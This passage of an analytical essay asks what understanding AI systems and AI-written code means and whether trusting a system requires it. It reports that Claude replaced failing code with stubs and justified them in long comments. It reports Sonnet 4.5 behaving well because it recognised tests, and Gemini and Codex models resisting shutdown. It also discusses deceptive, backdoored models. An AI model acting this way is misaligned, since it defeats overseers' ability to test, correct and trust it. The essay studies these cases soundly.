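ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They chose the weights at random and estimated the average output without running the networks. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes it.

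For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), it sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also estimated the probabilities of rare events more accurately. Using about as much computation as N sample runs, it sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for events with a probability of 1/(100N), which N runs would almost certainly miss.

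ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder, because training can make a few complicated relationships between neurons very important, and the current method ignores most such relationships.

In summer 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. They described random networks as a tractable starting point because trained ones are "remarkably hard". One entry shows a weakness in the comparison with sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), by a contestant called skye_nygaard, reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling. The entry used the same set of well-spread inputs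 for every network, which requires no knowledge of how a particular network works.

An estimate can beat sampling without explaining anything. Comparing it with sampling measures understanding only if the estimate is already mechanistic, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (31 August 2026), ARC's Jacob Hilton still describes the target as "surprisingly difficult to achieve" for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters. Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he is fairly confident that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He writes that nobody can yet use mechanistic analysis to predict how often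 GPT-5.6 will solve even simple, randomly generated maths problems.

### Accuracy on which inputs?

A mechanistic estimate applies to a particular distribution of inputs. The figure of 1 in 13,000 for the smallest network assumes that both numbers come from a standard normal distribution. If someone uses the network to compare pairs of measurements that differ by only 0.01% to 0.04%, it will be right when a pair is in one order and wrong when it is in the other. If the order is random, the network will be wrong about half the time.

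She could have seen the problem from the reasoning behind the estimate, because the formula for D covers every pair of numbers, but not from the estimate alone. Two explanations could therefore give the same correct estimate but differ greatly in what they reveal about unfamiliar inputs. ARC requires an explanation to help answer many questions, which partly distinguishes the two if the right questions are included.

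A complete explanation matters most for rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might barely affect the average training loss, yet become common later. ARC hopes that knowing why a model succeeds in training will make it possible to predict where it will fail.

Language models raise a further problem because the right answer can depend on facts about the world. The second-largest number can be defined exactly, but nobody can deduce from a model's weights alone that Austin is the capital of Texas. Wu and colleagues have in mind tasks with formal rules, such as board games and formal mathematics. Christiano lists the extension to models trained on real-world data among ARC's goals. This would require some way to separate what a model has learned about the world from how it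 computes with that knowledge.

### Explanations that only a machine can read

The explanation of the ten-parameter network takes up less than a page, but ARC doesn't expect explanations of large networks to be that short. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network itself and as incomprehensible to people. It would be written in a formal language, and an algorithm would read it and produce the estimates. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

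Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose aim differs from ARC's, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, people might eventually be able to read at least part of what ARC's algorithms find, though ARC's plan doesn't depend on this.

Suppose the plan works and an algorithm estimates that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If understanding means a person's grasp of how or why something works, nobody yet understands the model. The overseer has a figure, like the mathematician with a machine-checked proof she can't follow. The overseer's position is weaker in one respect, because the estimate could change if somebody finds a pattern it didn't account for. In ARC's main version of the plan, the algorithm doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the procedure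 that produces explanations is accurate on average over many rounds of training, but a reviewer who distrusts the developer may want more.

The overseer is still better off than the analyst with a copy of the network, who has to keep trying inputs until one fails. She could use the algorithm to find how often the model fails when its two largest inputs are close together, then when they are far apart, and work out her own explanation from the answers. The algorithm would then be an instrument for reaching an understanding, much as a telescope lets an astronomer see planets' moons that would otherwise be invisible.

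People can also understand the estimation method without understanding the networks they apply it to. Wu and colleagues can explain why their method works on wide random networks and why it breaks down as networks get deeper, so they know roughly when to trust its estimates. But as with a proof, someone still has to decide which catastrophe to ask about.

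## Understanding shared by a team, and code written by AI

ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be too big for a person to understand. An airliner or a large program is also too big for any one person to understand completely, but its builders can find its faults and change it without breaking it, so it would be odd to say that nobody understands it. The builders seem to understand it as a team, but it isn't obvious what that means, or what happens to the team's understanding when people leave.

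### A program's theory

The computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is what the programmers come to know while writing the program, rather than the program itself. He calls this knowledge a *theory*, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world, why it is written as it is, and how to fit in a change.

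Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A wrote it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full program text, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice. Even so, group B several times proposed patches that ignored the compiler's structure and would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

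Group B had enough information, since the documents described the structure at length, but they could not see which existing feature a new demand resembled. Naur thinks no document can supply this ability, because nobody can state criteria for such similarities, just as nobody can for the similarity of two faces or two tunes. New programmers have to learn it by working with people who already have it, much as people learn to play an instrument.

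Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. People notice only when they ask for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. He then softens this, saying that trying to revive a program is costly and may produce a theory that doesn't match the code, so a new team would usually do better to start over.

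The weaker claim is easier to believe. Naur relies on two cases that he or people he knew had experienced. The other is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. Programmers who had worked on it for years found its faults using their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't imagine any other document that would help. The cases show that good documents were not enough for those teams, but they don't show that documents could never be enough.

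If Naur is even partly right, a full set of Flint's helpful stories might let a newcomer use a program and check it part by part, but not extend it well.

### Complementary understanding

Naur describes a theory as something in each programmer's mind, which is hard to apply to a program that no one person can fully understand. He mentions a commercial system with 500 programmers but doesn't explain how 500 people could share one theory.

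Zhu and colleagues define collective understanding as a capacity. A group has it if its members have complementary understanding, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can maintain or renew all this as evidence or membership changes. No member has to understand everything, and the members don't have to agree.

Suppose 20 engineers share the program with 2,801 parts from the earlier worked example, so that each knows about 140 of them. Each engineer can check her share in 35 hours, instead of the 700 needed for the whole program. But if a fault extends from her parts into a colleague's, she has to know whom to ask, and they have to combine what they know. Boeing seems to have failed at this with the 737 MAX, since not all of the plane's certification documents reflected the changes to MCAS.

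Renewing a team's understanding also takes work. If each engineer has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, and only one person understands each part, the team can expect to lose its understanding of about 420 parts. If two people understand each part and leave independently, that number falls to about 63, but everyone has twice as much to learn.

Members of a team also have to rely on one another's word. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something when only other people have the full evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual member does.

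His argument concerns knowledge, and understanding seems harder to gain by trusting someone else. An engineer who has good reason to trust a colleague can know that the colleague's part works without understanding why, like the boy in Pritchard's example of the house fire. This may not matter as long as she can ask the colleague when something unexpected happens.

### When the members leave

If all 20 engineers left but their documents were complete and accurate, Naur would still consider the program dead. Zhu and colleagues would also say that the organisation had lost its collective understanding, because they think stored answers count towards understanding only if people can connect them to their own abilities. But by their definition, a new team could regain collective understanding by learning to use the documents, and its understanding would not have to match the old team's.

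Without the engineers, the new team can still know some of what they knew, in Hardwig's sense. If the records show that a competent person tested a part thoroughly, the team has reason to believe that it works. They can probably keep the program running under familiar conditions. Repairing or extending it is harder, because they will have questions that the documents don't answer and nobody to ask.

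Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest testing a handover before the old team leaves. The new team would have to find and combine the relevant expertise, explain what its knowledge covers, apply it to a problem, and identify questions that remain open. Delivering the documents would not count as success. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this design proposal with hypothetical cases and warn that passing such a test doesn't establish comprehensive understanding.

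### Code that nobody wrote by hand

Naur assumed that people write programs, so every program starts with someone who has its theory. This is no longer certain. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its programs) in May 2026. Both companies sell AI that writes code, and these are their own figures. The figures don't measure how much of the code anyone read or understood.

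Human review can fall behind. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. They examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting them. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to AI. Review changed even more:

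| Approximate share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company as a whole had produced before, it now produced 310. The number without any human review rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, but their share of all pull requests fell from 39% to about 21%.

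The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They note that this measure can miss defects and maintenance problems. Review is one way a team spreads knowledge of its code, but the measure also can't detect a loss of understanding. However, a developer who submits AI-written code may have studied it carefully, which the company's records wouldn't show. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may have changed less.

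Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported that AI-assisted colleagues send them more and larger changes to review, sometimes without taking much responsibility for them. This can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. The study quotes "Code must not be reviewed by humans," an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents.

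### One engineer and a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how much one person can now do with AI. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, which bought the project in 2025. In May 2026 he had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. It took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

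The translation added just over a million lines. Reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading about 3,800 lines an hour without sleeping. Sumner relied instead on tests that made more than a million checks, and on other copies of Claude assigned only to find mistakes in each change. He checked that these AI reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions, and read a lot of the code himself with the two side by side.

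Sumner claims that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code. This is plausible in Naur's terms, because the translation kept Bun's structure, and programmers who knew where a change belonged in the old version would know where it belongs in the new one. But those programmers had built their theory of the program by writing and maintaining the original, so the case is weak evidence about whether people would understand a program that AI had designed from the beginning.

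The claim also has exceptions. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but means something different. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, while Rust's "debug_assert!" skips it in the version that users receive. In one place, the skipped code was supposed to add a file to a record that Bun needed, and a programmer who read the Rust line as if it were Zig would have seen nothing wrong.

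### What programmers learn with AI help

Sumner already understood Bun. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much developers learn when a subject is new to them. The 52 participants knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

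The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and was not significantly faster. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the other group did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

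Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. The four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors averaged 65%. The two who let it write the code, then asked questions until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers might have done well anyway.

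The study measured what people learned about a library in less than an hour, not how well a team understands a large program after months of work with AI. The researchers also told participants to work as fast as they could. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that write code on their own, because developers then don't have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

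Later research on learning with AI is more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people who had AI help did worse when they later worked without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that they asked more often when help cost them less.

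The same question arises among experienced programmers. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for traces of AI use in their practice records, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even when only one has learned the skill, and that the results fit the idea that tests taken without AI can tell them apart. Because the study is observational, other differences between programmers may explain part of the pattern.

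He and colleagues also mention two 2026 studies that seem to disagree. Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that AI assistants weaken developers' understanding of their code, while Borg and colleagues found that code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to build on. Both could be right, since a later developer may find a program easy to work with even if its author understands it less well than authors used to.

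### Stories written by AI

AI may be able to make up for some of this loss. A language model can document a program, answer questions about it and reorganise it into clearer parts. Flint hoped for computer systems that produce artifacts together with helpful stories. Programs are a more promising case for this than trained networks because they are already written in a language people can read.

Sumner's project included something like this. Before the translation, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to carry patterns in the Zig code over to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Claude also went through the program's data structures and made a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Other copies of Claude used both documents to translate 1,448 files. The documents were evidently accurate enough for this, though the translation still needed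 many rounds of correction.

Naur would reply that documents don't convey a theory. But an AI that discusses proposed changes might do for a new team what group A did for group B. It would have to recognise a proposal that works but damages the design. Naur argued that nobody could write this ability down as rules, but language models acquire their abilities through training, not from written rules, so his argument doesn't rule out an AI having it. A team could test an AI on changes that a program's original designers had already judged.

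Even if the AI passed, people would not necessarily understand the program. They would be relying on the AI's good advice, much as Hardwig's physicists rely on one another. This seems less satisfactory when the AI also wrote the code and people are supposed to catch its mistakes.

Readers also have reason to doubt what an AI writes about its own code. When Sumner asked Claude to get the Rust code to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote suspiciously long comments explaining why workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the AI reviewers that if a workaround needed a paragraph to justify it, the code was wrong. Someone who believed the comments would have accepted code that Sumner wanted rewritten.

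### Checking the stories and their readers

To check whether a story is accurate, someone has to use it to predict what the program will do and compare the prediction with what happens. Zhu and colleagues propose this for simplified models of AI systems. They want developers to state which situations the comparison covers, include cases near the boundary, and disclose where the simplified model is unreliable. For code, tools can do some of the checking. The Rust compiler rejects many memory mistakes that Bun's programmers previously had to avoid by being careful, but Bun's million checks still did not catch the 19 faults.

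A team can also estimate how many mistakes remain in its documentation by planting some. Suppose somebody inserts 20 false statements into an AI-written manual, and a reviewer finds 15 of them, along with 30 genuine mistakes. If she is equally good at finding both kinds, she has found 75% of each, so the manual had about 40 genuine mistakes, of which about 10 remain. If the language model's mistakes are more plausible than the planted ones, more than 10 will remain.

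An accurate explanation of code doesn't help if nobody takes it in. One of Bun's 19 faults came from a number that determined how many file names the program could store. The Zig version used 2,048, but Claude put 64 in the Rust version, with a comment calling it a placeholder until a later phase of the work. The comment was true, but nobody replaced the number before the merge, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and users with large projects ran into it.

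An examiner can test whether people have absorbed a story by asking about something it doesn't mention. For a program, a test based on Naur's account could be to propose a new feature and ask where it belongs and what else it would affect. Asking readers whether the documentation is clear would be easier but much less informative. A high rating from another AI can't replace the test either, since such ratings were a poor guide in Ai and colleagues' circuit trial.

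The examiner also has to decide whether to allow AI help. If a developer will always have an AI assistant at work, a test without one understates what she can do. But if her job is to catch the assistant's mistakes, she should take the test without it, because otherwise she might pass by repeating its answers. Zhu and colleagues want the people responsible for a system to specify the permitted tools along with the task and the criteria.

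Finally, people need time to learn. At its peak, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines of Bun a minute, and no one can absorb a program at that rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting people learn on a separate schedule. An AI-made repair could go into use as soon as it passes its checks, while an engineer works out the fault for herself in a copy of the system. She would have to show that she understands the fault before the next decision that depends on her understanding. They warn that the demands of production can postpone this learning indefinitely unless someone is responsible for it.

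## Whether relying on a system requires understanding it

When an AI-made repair goes into use before any engineer has figured out how it works, people are relying on code that nobody understands. That may be acceptable for a programming tool, but Flint argues in *Search versus design* that it is not acceptable for an aircraft, a self-driving car or an advanced AI system. He says that black-box tests may be enough for a simple artifact, but that people have to know how a sophisticated one works before they can decide whether to trust it.

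Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- Testers can try only a finite number of cases.
- When a complex system does serious work, some of the cases they haven't tried matter.
- Only knowledge of how the system works can support claims about those cases.
- Nobody should rely on a system in a serious matter without support for such claims.

Flint doesn't state the last premise, but without it the others don't show that reliance requires understanding.

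The single-stage sorting networks fit the argument well, because they passed every ordinary test, yet someone who knew how they worked could have named the lists they would fail on. The Alignment Research Center's example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions also fits, because only someone who knew that structure could realistically estimate the risk.

Nobody disputes that tests are finite, but the other three premises all have opponents.

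### Models that can tell a test from real use

Testers who know nothing about how a system works can still use statistics to give some support to claims about untried cases. If they test it on n cases drawn at random from those it will handle in use, and it gets all of them right, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand cases, that bound is about 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

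Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, gives a reason to doubt this assumption for advanced AI. A model might try to deceive the people testing it, either because it has hidden goals or because it is imitating what it predicts a deceptive AI would do. Hubinger thinks models could fake good behaviour more easily than they could hide an ability. Further training on a task pushes a model to use whatever ability it has. But a model that pretends to be well behaved already gives the answers that training rewards, so training has nothing to correct.

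Such a model could also be triggered by a signal that testers can't produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes that nobody has found. A model that misbehaved only when its input contained those primes would pass every test anyone can run today.

For years this worry was mostly theoretical, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a real case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate of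 misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The direction might also have represented ideas related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but say researchers should check for it. They also consider current tests of this kind highly contrived, so 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. The case still gives reviewers a reason not to assume that a test represents ordinary use. More realistic tests would help, but most of the easy ways to make them rely on text written by language models, which other models can detect.

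Suppose a model would misbehave in 8% of situations in use, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail 8% of the rest, or 0.08% of all tests, so it would have a 45% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. A tester who saw that record would put the failure rate below 0.3%. More tests of the same kind would eventually catch a failure, but the tester would still underestimate the failure rate in use by a factor of 100.

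Hubinger therefore wants reviewers to assess how well developers understand a model as well as how it behaves.

### Drugs with no known mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that a general requirement for explainable medical AI is unfounded and could harm patients. He argues that we can support claims about untried cases without knowing how something works, because a good clinical trial supports claims about patients who were not in it.

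London adds that theories about how treatments work have often misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer than those who didn't. A false theory doesn't count as understanding on the working definition, but the surgeons presumably felt that they understood until the trials corrected them.

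London seems to be right about drugs. Future patients broadly resemble the patients in a trial, and a drug acts the same way whether or not a trial is under way. Doctors also keep monitoring a drug after approval and can withdraw it if it proves harmful. Developers can copy much of this by releasing a system in stages and monitoring it, as long as its failures are small enough to learn from.

The statistical evidence used in drug trials is harder to get for AI systems. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million patients. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a model that answers ten million requests a day would fail about ten times a day.

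Accurate predictions can also hide a reason not to rely on a system. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. In the hospital records, these patients did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have sent away people who badly needed treatment. Tests on similar records would only have confirmed the network's accuracy. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which doctors could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

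A supporter of London could reply that the hospital should test the network on the decision it is supposed to improve. That test would probably expose the problem, but it would harm some of the patients in it.

### A record of reliability

In 2018 the philosophers of science Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek generalised the appeal to good results in a view they called *computational reliabilism*. They hold that people can have good reason to believe a computer simulation even if nobody can follow all its steps, as long as it comes from a reliable process. Evidence of reliability includes checks of the program against its equations and against the world, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Like London, they hold that evidence other than knowledge of a system's workings can support claims about untried cases.

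Their view explains how someone can reasonably accept the four-colour theorem without following the computer's part of the proof. It is harder to apply to trained networks. Climate scientists can't follow every calculation in a simulation, but they know the physics that its equations express. A language model has no such equations to check it against, so its users have to depend more on its track record, and when the developer replaces the model, the new one has hardly any.

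A system's track record also applies only to certain conditions. To decide which part of a single-stage sorting network's record is relevant to a new batch of lists, a user has to know that spacing matters. This requires knowing more than the overall success rate, but it doesn't require knowing the weights.

The premise about untried cases is therefore too strong. A system's good record can support claims about new cases that resemble those already tried. People need to know how the system works when new cases may differ in ways that matter, or when nobody knows which differences matter.

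### People, and systems that tolerate errors

In Flint's sorting example, a single wrong output would kill many living beings. A commenter argued that everyone relies on people whose brains they can't inspect, and said they would trust the network over a human sorter after several million tests, provided the kind of input didn't change. Flint thought this was a low bar, since people are terrible at repetitive tasks. The commenter replied that society accepts the same bar for nuclear reactors, biosecurity and factories.

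The commenter also objected to the example itself, arguing that if many people would die unless a human sorted every list perfectly, the sensible response would be to redesign the system. On this view, the cases in which a component hasn't been tested need not matter, because engineers can build a system that tolerates the component's mistakes.

Sorting is easy to check. A short program can go through the network's output once and check that no number is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains the same numbers as the input. If either check fails, the program passes the original list to an ordinary sorting program. The network will still fail on the numbers from 40 to 55, but the user will get a sorted list. She can rely on this arrangement even if nobody understands the network, as long as somebody understands the checker and the backup.

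Most work that matters is harder to check than a sorted list. Where no simple checker exists, engineers can run several components and take the majority answer. If each of three components is wrong 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But three single-stage networks would all fail on the same closely spaced numbers, so taking the majority answer would help little. To judge whether mistakes are independent, engineers need to know something about what causes them.

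Flint replied that very few systems can tolerate a mistake no matter which component it is in, since programmers constantly depend on basic functions such as finding the larger of two numbers. He also thought that an advanced AI should never break certain rules, such as one against pushing the temperature of the atmosphere outside the range that people can survive.

The commenter answered that an AI would do something so drastic only on purpose, much as people don't jump into volcanoes by accident. The commenter saw the real danger as the AI's motives changing in some unusual situation. That could happen to a human assistant too, and the commenter would still be very glad to have one who wanted the right things. The commenter conceded that people will probably hand over more and more decisions to AI, so its mistakes will matter more, but thought this raised the standard without requiring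 every output to be correct.

The comparison with people is weaker if Hubinger is right about deception. An employee can also behave well during a trial period and badly afterwards, but an employer knows a lot about people, including what usually tempts or deters them. That knowledge may not carry over to an AI. A company can also run thousands of copies of one model, all of which would share any hidden motive.

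### Whether large models are too complex to explain

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that nobody should expect a part-by-part explanation of a large model. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can grasp takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones.

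They also point to a decade of disappointing results. One early method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network, but a 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but the parts they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

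In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts disputes the idea that interpretability research has led nowhere. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image networks to find a better network, and later discoveries about attention heads helped researchers design new types of language model. These are real benefits, but improving a model does not necessarily enable people to vouch for it.

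Even if full understanding is out of reach, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, the argument from trust could still be sound. If reliance requires understanding and nobody can understand large models, nobody should rely on them in serious matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott avoid this conclusion by denying that the necessary knowledge has to be mechanistic. Meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and they recommend that AI researchers likewise study patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks and colleagues have used this approach to make models more honest and more resistant to attack.

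A person who knows what such patterns do has some understanding of a model, much as Simon's observer can follow the temperature of a building with one thermometer per room. But the objection about unusual cases applies here too, since a description of broad patterns also leaves out detail. Meteorologists can find out how much the missing detail matters by comparing each day's forecast with the weather, but nobody can make that comparison for a kind of failure that has never occurred.

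Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also take the life sciences as a model but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that divide-and-conquer methods of explanation don't provide this understanding. They want researchers to uncover the system's functional organisation with strategies biologists already use, an approach they call mechanistic interpretability. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "mechanistic" means. Hendrycks and Hiscott use it for work that starts from neurons and circuits, while Kästner and Crook include the organisation of the whole system.

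### How much understanding is enough

Most of what researchers can offer is partial knowledge of how a model works. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems that bear on the safety of future AI, tries the simplest methods first, and judges progress by success at a concrete task.

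The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, close relatives of the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use. Measures of how well these reproduced a model's activity kept improving, but nobody could say how much the improvement mattered. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the features the autoencoders found. They had expected detectors built from these features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than simpler detectors did, but for the most part they were wrong. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders also did no better than the direction found with one pair of prompts.

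The team's study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how useful a partial explanation can be. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, it always allowed the shutdown. Earlier experiments found that written reasoning can be misleading, but here the researchers used it to make a prediction, which they then tested.

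Palisade, a research group, found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted even with the same clarification. Nanda and colleagues couldn't find out why because they had no access to those models' internals.

The pragmatists suspect that networks contain some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore or limit the messy part. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, writes that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. On the argument from trust, the pragmatists accept that knowledge of a model helps with untried cases, but they reject the last premise if "support" means something close to a guarantee, because they think partial knowledge can reduce the risk enough to be worth pursuing.

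The case for working on partial understanding is mainly about how researchers should spend their time. Someone could accept it and still think that partial understanding doesn't justify putting a model in charge of a power grid.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding networks. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, accepts the premises and thinks that shallow knowledge won't support claims about future models, which may be very different from today's. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software that someone fixed by changing settings until the fault went away, so nobody can tell when it will come back. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice that a change will break it.

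One reader who supported Gao added that simple methods may lose their value as developers come to depend on them. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, they also reward it for hiding whatever the detector picks up. This extends Hubinger's worry to tests of a model's internal activity.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique of Google DeepMind's position, objects to judging interpretability research by success at tasks, because work on a model's internals takes more resources than black-box methods but has to compete with them on the same tasks. Only work that outperforms those methods survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay gives the example of tools that describe a network's activity in words. These tools can make up the thoughts they are supposed to monitor, and users can't trace a description back to the part of the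 activity that produced it.

Another reader doubted that Gao's goal is possible, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in her head. She might look up the relevant detail to answer a question, but to be certain of her answer she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. If she settles for a strong but uncertain argument, the reader saw little reason to call her approach ambitious rather than pragmatic.

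Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks it is worth pursuing. He says researchers can already devise tests of understanding so strict that every existing method scores zero, so they measure progress with weaker tests. ARC could not completely explain an AlgZoo model with only 432 parameters, which suggests that researchers are far from fully understanding large models. Until they can, anyone who insists on full understanding has to keep large models out of serious work or surround them with checks that people do understand.

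## Standards by which reviewers could judge understanding

Surrounding an untrusted system with checks that people understand is an old idea in computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to keep them out of files they had no right to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The hardest case was a legitimate user who wrote a program to take control of the machine.

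### A core small enough to check

The panel proposed a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, the monitor checks a list of what the program's user is allowed to do and blocks the attempt if it isn't permitted. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

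The size condition makes comprehension part of the definition of a secure computer. The panel reasoned that if nobody can establish that the mechanism works correctly in every case, there is no basis for certifying the computer.

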